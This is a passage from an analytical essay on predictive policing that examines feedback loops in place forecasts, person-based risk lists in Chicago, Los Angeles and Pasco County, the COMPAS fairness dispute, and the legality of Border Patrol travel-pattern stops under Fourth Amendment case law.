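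PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Brian MacDonald, who ran the company, said that police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that her study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure to compare with police records. She thought any model that treated police records as an accurate measure of crime would have the same problem. MacDonald's defence of his product is fair, but in making it he also concedes that the software would be unsafe for some kinds of crime.

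### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically how far such a feedback loop can go. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls, each standing for a recorded crime. The colour of the ball drawn each day decides which district the officer visits, and the ball then goes back in the urn. If he discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in too. Patrols therefore go out in proportion to past discoveries.

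Suppose police uncover a crime on 10 per cent of visits to district A and 11 per cent of visits to district B. A fair division would give B 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4 per cent. The table shows what happens instead.

| B's share of balls in the urn | Chance of a new record from A today | Chance of a new record from B today | B's share of new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 52.4% |
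| 60% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 90.8% |

In every row, B's share of new records is higher than its share of old ones. The process doesn't stop at 52.4 per cent because B's advantage counts twice, once through its slightly higher crime and again through the extra visits it gets. B eventually gets almost all the patrols. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the result depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start.

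With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent and 50 balls of each colour at the start, B would typically need something like a trillion recorded crimes to reach 90 per cent of the patrols. The drift is much faster if the crime rates are further apart and the software discards old records, as PredPol did. Ensign and colleagues simulated this over 1,000 days for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. On their estimates, one area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

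They also found a remedy. Whenever the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if it is the other colour. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10 per cent and A has been getting 900 of every 1,000 visits. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, leaving about nine from each district, so the records correctly show equal crime rates. A police force could filter its data like this without changing the forecasting software. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts stayed close to the true ratio, though they still varied a lot.

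### Crimes that victims report

Defenders of place forecasts can reply that most burglaries enter the records because victims report them, not because patrols find them. A householder who comes home to a broken window calls the police whether or not an officer has been nearby. Reports therefore keep arriving from districts that nobody patrols, and the urn model leaves out this information.

The mathematics largely supports this reply. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if victims' reports count for half of the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6 per cent of the patrols, when the correct share is 52.4 per cent. In the Oakland example, the busier area would get about 60 per cent instead of 56.7. An error of a few percentage points is a much smaller problem than a district with no patrols. However, Ensign and colleagues stress that the error does not disappear, and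 PredPol's algorithm still drifted in their simulations.

Their calculation assumes that victims everywhere report crime at its true rate. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting also depends on how much a community trusts the police, and that nobody knows how this balances against the bias from patrols. In the federal survey that The Markup cites, white victims were less likely to report violence than Black or Hispanic victims, which could make some white neighbourhoods look safer than they are.

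Patrols might also reduce recorded crime. If a visible police car deters burglars, a marked cell's recorded burglaries and score will both fall. In Southwest Division, the share of crimes inside the program's cells dropped from 4.7 to 3.9 per cent when officers were patrolling them, but that is a difference of eight crimes and could easily be due to chance.

The strength of the feedback loop therefore depends on what data a force puts into the model. The risk is fairly low for burglary and car theft but high for drug possession, which usually has no victim to report it. The three Los Angeles divisions forecast only property crime, but Plainfield's predictions included gun crime, and Shreveport's model used juvenile arrest records. A force can make a weak loop strong by adding a data source, and an officer looking at the finished map would not see the difference.

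Patrols can fall unevenly on different groups even without a feedback loop. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found that neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off. In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The team found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. These figures do not show whether the extra patrols followed real crime, but mistaken stops harm people in either case.

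### What became of the software

As Geolitica prepared to close at the end of 2023, SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code behind Geolitica's predictions, so the Plainfield results are weak evidence of how accurate the replacement is. SoundThinking had also bought HunchLab in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. Two of the best-known forecasting programs thus ended up with a firm known for its gunshot detectors, an example of the bundling that the R Street Institute describes. Britain is still preparing its national crime map.

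### The officer in the marked cell

A place forecast leaves an officer more room for judgement than a flag on a named person. It gives the officer a reason to drive down a street but no information about anyone there. In the worked example, even a cell with two recent crimes would have no crime on 97 shifts out of 100, and almost everyone in it would be a resident or a passer-by.

Officers in the trials used their discretion in following the forecasts. In Southwest Division, some patrol units spent nearly 10,000 minutes in the marked cells over the whole trial and others spent less than 1,000. Commanders also let officers choose their own tactics once they arrived. HunchLab's developers had heard from another city that officers found it boring to visit the same places repeatedly, so in Philadelphia they had the software vary the selected places slightly, which made its predictions less accurate.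 The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former Geolitica customer, wrote that her officers routinely questioned the predictions and believed their own experience led them to similar conclusions.

Much less is known about how officers judged the people they found in a cell than about whether they went there. The Los Angeles researchers measured the minutes officers spent in the cells but had no detailed logs of what they did. In Philadelphia, observers in patrol cars recorded the main activity every 15 minutes, using categories such as "car inside grids" and "on break", but their form had no category for the grounds of a stop. An officer who has just seen a street marked on a map might find a man standing on the corner more suspicious. New York officers stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas even without such a map.

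Arrest figures offer only indirect evidence of whether a forecast affects officers' judgement. In 11 police departments that shared their data, The Markup found that the arrest rate in an area was the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. But few departments could show whether officers had gone to the predicted places, so officers may simply have ignored the map. The Markup (2021) also notes that PredPol's founders reported similar arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles whether software or analysts chose the hot spots. Both sets of hot spots were marked for officers, so both could have affected their judgement in the same way. To test for an effect, a police force would have to record the reasons for every stop, as New York's did, and compare stops in the same streets on days with and without a prediction.

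## Whether personal risk scores pick out the right people

Unlike a patrol map, a person-based list gives an officer names, photographs and often home addresses. Police in Chicago, Los Angeles and Pasco County, Florida, drew up such lists in the 2010s and have since abandoned them. Researchers have studied the tools that courts and prisons use to score people, especially one called COMPAS, much more closely than the police lists.

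### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The first version of Chicago's list, in 2013, was based on arrest and murder records. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation for RAND, explains that the model used only two facts about a person. The first was how many people arrested with him had later become murder victims. The second was the same count for people who had been arrested with his co-arrestees. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the predicted risk by more than the last. Some people's predicted risk was thousands of times that of the general public, so the designers capped the score at "500+". Headquarters staff then edited the results, and in March 2013 the police had a list of 426 people.

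District commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the list. Most told their officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting their homes or by speaking to them if they came across them. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with people who had similar scores and records but had been left off. Over the next year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. The Chicago police's explanation was that, after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, which was meant to identify likely murder victims.

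The evaluation was not designed to test the model, but its figures give some idea of how accurate the list was. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the following year, three were on it. That is 0.7 per cent of the 426 people listed, about 50 times the rate for the whole city, so the model had found people in unusual danger. Yet only 29 people on the list, or 6.8 per cent, were either shot or arrested for a shooting that year, and the rest had no recorded part in one.

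Later versions added facts such as age at latest arrest, weapons arrests and having been shot, and covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. The scores covered people arrested for speeding but not gunshot victims with no arrests.

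The size of the list makes one of the department's claims less impressive. In 2016 the police said that more than 70 per cent of the people shot so far that year were on it, according to Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice. If they were counting everybody with a score, a list of recent arrestees might have done about as well, since 79 per cent of the murder victims in the RAND study had a criminal history. The model's developers had a better figure, that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five.

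The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score. Arrests counted towards a score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted. Every sworn officer could look up the scores. One district intelligence officer told the inspectors that everyone with a score was a gang member, when in fact about 16 per cent were. The police used the scores to offer people social services, but also as one possible criterion for tougher prosecution. They shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

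Robert McDaniel was 22 when a police commander came to his home in the summer of 2013. He had several arrests but only one minor conviction, according to Knight Science Journalism. H2O, a collection of legal casebooks, records that the police told him he was more likely than 99.9 per cent of Chicagoans to be shot or to be connected with a shooting. That figure ranked him against other residents and did not give his chance of being involved in a shooting. Most people ranked that high were not involved in any shooting over the next year.

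McDaniel later told The Verge that he was shot on two occasions because neighbours who noticed the police visits took him for an informer. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which retells the story, says he was listed partly because of where he lived, although the first model did not use addresses. One man's account cannot prove that the list caused the shootings, and the RAND study found no general increase in victimisation. But his account suggests that a visit meant to protect someone can put him in danger even if the prediction was sound, a harm that no measure of accuracy would capture.

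### Points in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used analysts and a points table instead of a statistical model. Operation LASER began in 2011 and combined patrols of violent areas with lists of "chronic offenders". The table shows the points set out in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

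| Fact about the person | Original points | Rule from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

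The 12 people with the most points in each police area went on its list. Analysts then produced a bulletin on each person for officers to use in "proactive police work". Department staff said a "quality" contact was an interview with someone about an incident involving a gun, though no document defined the term. Since officers could seek out and interview listed people, being on the list could lead to a person getting more points.

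The inspectors visited eight police areas and found that many had not followed the formula. Two did not use points at all. Five took names informally from officers in the field. Three of these worked out the points only afterwards, so they could enter the names in the database, which made the officers' suspicions look like the result of a calculation.

CBS News reported that almost half of the chronic offenders had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. Of the 233 people on the active lists, 84 per cent were Latino or African American. The inspector general did not call this overrepresentation, because the proportions were similar among people arrested for violent crimes. That comparison is fair only if arrests reflect violence equally well in every group.

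The evidence that LASER worked came mainly from Newton, the first area to try it, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The firm that evaluated the programme had also helped design it, under a contract worth about $413,000, and its figures cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the extra patrols. The inspectors who examined the later records found that most people listed as chronic offenders had had little or no contact with the police, who often could not find them.

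The department dropped the lists in August 2018 and the rest of LASER in April 2019. A spokesman called the data "inconsistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The police chief still credited the department's data programmes with the lowest crime rates in years.

### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff of Pasco County, near Tampa, went much further in acting on his list. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that his office chose "prolific offenders" based on arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and its analysts' decisions. According to The Markup's summary of the newspaper's findings, deputies checked on the people listed more than 12,500 times, and at least one in ten of those people were minors. Many of the young people had only one or two earlier arrests.

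The office also labelled some schoolchildren "at risk". According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*, one D grade in a semester or three or four absences in a quarter was enough. Being the victim of certain crimes also counted. Criteria this broad seem unlikely to separate future offenders from children who were just having a bad year.

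During the visits, deputies looked for reasons to issue citations, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024) describes body-camera footage of a deputy telling a mother that they are citing her because her son is on the list. Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the families, but some of the most damaging evidence is in the sheriff's own records, including an email in which a deputy wrote that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison". If deputies keep visiting a house until they find an offence, a correct prediction that its occupants would break the law is little evidence of how dangerous they were.

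The sheriff's office pointed to a fall in property crime. The Tampa Bay Times found that neighbouring forces had seen a similar fall without such a programme, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. Law & Liberty's *The Dangers of Policing by Algorithm* adds that some families left the county to escape the visits, which at best would have moved any future crime elsewhere.

Four residents, one on the list and three with children on it, sued in 2021. The case settled for $105,000 in December 2024, just before trial. In the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the parties state that the checks went beyond the ordinary freedom to knock on someone's door, including at night, and interfered with family relationships and personal liberty. The sheriff declared that he had ended the programme and would not return to anything substantially similar, and the federal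 court can enforce the agreement.

Wilson says the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. The wording is close to such an admission, but it also states that he "denies liability" and that the court had not found his written policies unconstitutional on their face. His office told Reason (2024) it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment from Northpointe, later renamed Equivant. Its 137-item questionnaire covers such things as a defendant's criminal record, friends and work, but not race. The software gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Judges in several states have used these scores, and in *State v. Loomis* Wisconsin's highest court allowed them at sentencing, with conditions.

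In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues. They obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. Two months later, Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied with different calculations using the same data.

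| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| **ProPublica's measures** | | |
| Flagged, among people *not* rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| **Northpointe's measures** | | |
| Rearrested, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among people not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe answered that flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since about six in ten flagged people in each were rearrested.

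The economist Matias Barenstein later found that ProPublica had kept too many rearrested people in its sample. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45 to 36 per cent but hardly changes the false positive rates, so the disagreement remains.

### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

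FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate of rearrest and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people the tool did not flag.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN are rearrested, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

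Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags are later arrested (a PPV of 0.6), and it fails to flag 40% of those who are later arrested (an FNR of 0.4). The groups differ only in their base rates of arrest, which are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those rearrested) | 300 | 180 |
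| All people flagged (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

If the base rates differ, the tool cannot make all three measures equal across the two groups unless it makes no mistakes. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent with the same PPV, it would have to miss about 74 per cent of the people in that group who are rearrested. It could use a different threshold for each group, but then a flag would indicate a different likelihood of rearrest in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

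This shows that Northpointe did not simply make an arithmetic error, but not that it chose the right measure. A judge reading a score wants to know how many people like this defendant are rearrested, which is what Northpointe measured. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about his chance of being wrongly flagged. How much weight each measure deserves depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a text message reminding him of his court date, a wrong flag does him almost no harm, but if it keeps him in jail, he may lose his job.

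### Arrests are not offences

Every figure in the COMPAS table depends on arrests. The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent show how often police arrested people again, which can differ from how often those people committed crimes. Some offenders are never caught, and some people who are arrested have committed no crime.

In a hypothetical case, 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and three-quarters in the second, perhaps because they patrol the second group's neighbourhood more heavily. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would flag 200 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and an auditor who checked it against arrest records would find no errors. But an offender in the second group would be 50 per cent more likely to be flagged, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

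Collecting more arrest data would not reveal the bias, because the arrests used to test the tool are biased in the same way as the arrests used to build it. The drug-arrest figures from Oakland suggest that the bias can be severe for possession. It is probably smaller for serious violence, which victims and hospitals often report, and may even be in the opposite direction. If police solve fewer shootings in neighbourhoods where witnesses distrust them, arrests there will understate the violence.

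A developer could predict convictions instead, which would remove some baseless arrests. But a conviction usually starts with an arrest, so people the police never catch would still count as successes. Chicago's inspector general recommended that any future model treat arrests with and without convictions differently.

### Strangers and short formulas

COMPAS was also no more accurate than much simpler methods. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and asked them to predict which Broward defendants would be rearrested within two years. Participants saw a short description of each defendant, with their age, sex, charge and criminal record. On average, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. The majority view on each defendant was right in 67 per cent of cases, and COMPAS was right in about 65 per cent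 for the same defendants.

A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions also reached 67 per cent accuracy. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues got similar accuracy from a short rule that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but statistical models predicted better than people in three other datasets. One reason for the difference was that Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each answer whether it was right. People did much worse without this feedback, which judges seldom get so promptly. The models also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant, probably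 because people find it hard to combine many facts.

This supports Meehl's view that formulas usually combine facts better than people do. It gives little support for using COMPAS, because it doesn't show that a questionnaire with 137 items predicts better than a formula with two. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in 2020 that secrecy was a more serious problem with COMPAS than the unfairness ProPublica alleged, because defendants cannot easily find mistakes in a calculation they are not allowed to see. If a short public formula predicts as well, courts gain little accuracy by using a secret one.

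### Scores in use now

The three police lists are gone, but police forces still buy predictive software. In the January 2026 essay *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, Spitler reports that Palantir's Gotham comes with assurances that it can pinpoint potential crime locations, and that other companies sell software that combines records to identify possible suspects. Los Angeles analysts had used Palantir's software to vet candidates for the LASER lists. A tool that searches records for suspects may not produce a score, which makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to count. In Britain, Andy Marsh's plan to identify the 1,000 most dangerous men would create another list of individuals.

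Scores remain more firmly established in prisons and probation. Louisiana has made a low risk score a condition of parole. The US Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can earn earlier release. A Justice Department review in 2021 found that PATTERN predicted reasonably well overall but overestimated general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. This fault differs from the one ProPublica found in COMPAS, because the same PATTERN score corresponded to different reoffending rates in different groups.

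The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to check PATTERN every year and publish the results. Regular checks matter because a formula can go out of date as people and policing change, which was part of the problem with OxRec in the Netherlands. Police tools rarely face a comparable test. Joh told the National Academies workshop that agencies generally adopt police technology without first weighing its costs and benefits.

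## Whether a computed flag can justify a stop

The US Border Patrol, a branch of CBP, flags drivers as suspicious because of where they have been. It has published even less about its results than Chicago's police did about their list. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) pieced together an account of the programme for the Associated Press from court records, government documents and interviews with eight former officials.

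Roadside cameras photograph passing number plates, and software records each plate number and its location. Some cameras belong to the Border Patrol, which hides them in traffic barrels. The agency also gets data from the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. An algorithm flags unusual movements for an agent to inspect. Quick trips to the border region, driving on back roads and using a rental car can all count as suspicious. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an odd route.

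The agent may then alert local police, who follow the car until they see a traffic offence. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Officers found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer spent about $20,000 on legal fees.

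Alek Schott, an equipment salesman from near Houston, had a similar experience in March 2022. He had met a businesswoman at a hotel, driven with her to a product demonstration near the border and dropped her off. STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026) describes how a contact in Laredo reported this to sheriff's deputies as a "one-day turnaround", a pattern they associated with smuggling. Deputy Joel Babb stopped Schott for allegedly drifting over a lane marking, but Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had not. Deputies held him for 76 minutes and searched his truck after a drug dog alerted, but found nothing.

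CBP told Tau and Burke that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It said it could not give operational details for national security reasons.

### Bank records and road trips

Some Border Patrol units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, also analyze people's financial habits. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed in September 2026 that the teams pass information to local police about people whom nobody suspects of a particular crime. Two teams are known, one covering part of the Canadian border and one part of the Mexican border. CBP has 20 sectors and declined to say whether other sectors have teams, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

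The evidence comes mainly from one stop. The Montana Highway Patrol pulled over Kyle Olson, citing an obstructed number plate. A Border Patrol agent had told the patrol about "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to a DHS document quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. Olson was carrying cannabis products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. His wages might have looked like drug money, but CBP won't say which transactions it examines. It also declined to say whether it had a warrant, though it says the work complies with the law and privacy rules.

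In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an interviewer suggested to Joseph Cox, the 404 Media reporter, that the method had worked, since police charged Olson with drug possession and driving under the influence. Cox called the point fair. But a US court judges a stop by what the officers knew beforehand, and one success does not show how many other drivers police stopped without finding a crime. It is also unclear whether a model picked Olson out. The document describes an agent reviewing databases, so the agent may have acted on an old-fashioned hunch, but with much more data.

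The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published further cases in October 2026. An FBI agent stopped Grace Knowles, who was driving from Virginia to Florida, supposedly for spending too long in the left lane. He then told her that a system had flagged her travel patterns, and showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car. *Police are using AI to track where you drive*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that he doubted she had been to New Orleans because no camera there had recorded her car, until she produced a museum pamphlet. The ACLU has not identified the software and relies on Knowles's account. The incident still illustrates a likely source of error, since missing camera data can make a truthful driver appear to be lying.

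In a Wisconsin case, police used Flock, a commercial network of plate readers, to find that a man often drove to Michigan, where cannabis is legal. They cited those trips to help justify searching his car, according to Pplware's *Como redes de câmaras inteligentes já ajudam a polícia a identificar condutores*. In this case, at least, the travel pattern was on the record and a lawyer could dispute it.

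### Giving the court another reason

Officers often leave the flag out when they justify a stop to a court. Lawyers use the term "parallel construction" for getting a lead from one source and then building a separate justification for the court. The ACLU of Maine traces the name to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used the technique to hide leads that came from the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance. Border Patrol agents and local police call their version a "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stop.

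Suppose a software flag leads a deputy to follow a car. The driver changes lanes without signalling, and the deputy stops her and finds drugs. His report says he stopped the car for the lane change. The defence lawyer asks the judge to exclude the drugs as evidence, and the judge considers whether the driver signalled. If she did not, the stop was lawful. Nobody asks how the software chose her or how often it is wrong, because neither the judge nor the defence lawyer knows it was involved.

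If the deputy finds nothing, there is usually no criminal case. The driver could sue, but she probably thinks the deputy was just unusually strict about traffic violations. Courts therefore see few of the mistaken flags, and when a flag does lead to evidence, the case reaches them as an ordinary traffic stop.

Officials have worked to keep details of the program secret. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras. Babb testified that his reports used the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge" to acknowledge a tip without saying much about it. CBP also instructed local governments in Texas and Arizona to withhold records, arguing in Texas that disclosure would help people avoid detection. That is a reasonable argument for keeping camera locations secret, but officials could give a judge the program's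 error rate without revealing those locations.

Schott's case reached a jury because he had a video of his driving. Without a traffic offence to rely on, the county had to defend the stop on other grounds. In September 2026 the jury found that the stop, the prolonged detention and the search all violated the Fourth Amendment, and awarded him the $76 he asked for. The verdict did not settle how much weight a travel pattern should carry as evidence, since juries do not publish their reasoning.

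### Facts that an officer can state

The Supreme Court set the modern rule on brief stops in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective watched two men walk past the same shop window and peer in, about a dozen times between them. He thought they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found guns. The Court upheld his actions because he could point to "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. He had seen the men's behaviour himself, and it suggested a particular crime.

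Defenders of travel flags can find more support in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). A sensor in Arizona detected a vehicle on a remote road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, at an hour when Border Patrol agents were changing shifts. An agent drove out and found a minivan. The driver stiffened and did not look at him, and the children in the back waved in an oddly mechanical way. An appeals court had given most of these facts little or no weight, largely because each could be innocent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that judges must consider the totality of the circumstances and respect the inferences an agent draws from experience.

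Software that combines innocent-looking journeys into a suspicious pattern does something similar. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Court also accepted facts that matched a written profile of drug couriers. Sokolow had flown from Honolulu to Miami, a 20-hour round trip, for a 48-hour stay. But he had also paid $2,100 in cash for his tickets and travelled under a name that did not match his telephone listing. The Court required the agents to state the facts behind their suspicion, so saying only that he fitted the profile would not have been enough. An officer who knows only that software has flagged someone as suspicious cannot meet that requirement.

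An officer does not always need to know the facts himself. In *United States v. Hensley*, the Court allowed police to stop a man based on another department's flyer, provided that the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. Babb could likewise have relied on the message from Laredo if someone there had reasonable suspicion. But if an opaque model flagged the car, there may be no one who knows why.

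The facts must also point to a crime, as well as be accurate. In *Florida v. J.L.*, an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Police found him there, searched him and found a gun, but the Court held the search unlawful because an accurate description did not show that the caller knew about the gun. A plate reader can correctly record every town Schott drove through, but the record would look the same whether or not his truck contained drugs.

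The suspicion officers need depends partly on location. At the border, they may conduct routine searches without suspicion, and at fixed checkpoints inland they may briefly stop every car. A patrol that picks out one moving car still needs reasonable suspicion, although the Court said in *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* that agents may consider the distance to the border and the usual traffic in the area. The same trip is weaker evidence farther inland, where more drivers have ordinary reasons to make it. One Border Patrol camera near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico.

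### Pretext and its limits

Police can avoid most of these questions by waiting for a traffic offence. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes officers in Washington suspected two men in a truck of dealing drugs. They stopped it after the driver waited too long at a junction and turned without signalling. The Court held unanimously that the officers' motive did not matter under the Fourth Amendment, because they had probable cause to believe the driver had broken traffic law. Choosing drivers by race would still violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

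Police can find a traffic violation to justify stopping almost any driver. "There's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for," Babb said of the Texas traffic code in his deposition. After *Whren*, the violation can justify the stop even if police chose the driver because of a computed flag.

But a traffic offence permits only a traffic stop. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Court held that police may not prolong a finished stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. To show that suspicion, police may have to rely on the travel history as evidence.

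In 2026, a deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, began following Melisa Kyle for no apparent reason except her California plate. No algorithm had flagged her car. He looked it up in two plate-reader databases and got more than 50 sightings from the previous month, then stopped her for traffic offences. After giving her a warning and returning her licence, he detained her for a dog sniff. Officers found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

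In October 2026 the federal judge, Sara Hill, excluded the drugs from evidence. The government had cited Kyle's short trip, luggage, rental car and nervousness, among other things, but Hill thought these described many innocent road trips, as RedState's *Flock Around and Find Out* (2026) recounts. The Border Patrol also looks for short trips and rental cars. If other judges agree with Hill, an algorithm that detects such signs will not by itself give police enough reason to prolong a stop, even when the driver turns out to be a smuggler.

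Hill also ruled that searching a month of Kyle's movements across several states required a warrant. The government had argued that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy’s warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment*. Hill acknowledged that nearly every earlier court to consider the question had sided with the police, and Flock told reporters that it expected an appeal. Her ruling does not bind other courts. If higher courts adopted it, police would need probable cause to search the travel records that are meant to give them reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard. A program that searches everyone's journeys for suspects could then hardly operate.

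### From the owner to the driver

The Supreme Court has come closest to approving a stop based on a computer record in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A deputy checked the plate of a passing pickup truck and learned that its owner, Charles Glover, had lost his licence. The deputy saw no traffic offence and did not look to see who was driving, but correctly assumed that it was Glover.

The Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one. Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that inferring a car's owner is probably driving it was common sense and required no special training. He added that other facts could dispel the suspicion, such as the officer seeing a woman in her twenties at the wheel when the owner was a man in his sixties.

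*Glover* therefore allows police to rely on a probability about drivers in general. But the database supplied a specific fact, that the owner could not legally drive, and police had to infer only that the owner was the driver. A judge can assess that inference from ordinary experience. Few judges have any experience of how often people who make short trips to Carrizo Springs are smugglers, so common sense cannot replace data on that question.

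Elena Kagan agreed with the result but wrote separately that a defendant could still challenge such a stop with statistics. She thought that if an officer's past stops on this basis had rarely caught an unlicensed owner, that record could be enough to defeat reasonable suspicion. Sonia Sotomayor, the lone dissenter, feared that the majority's reasoning would let police stop people on little more than a demographic profile.

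### Whether the output is enough

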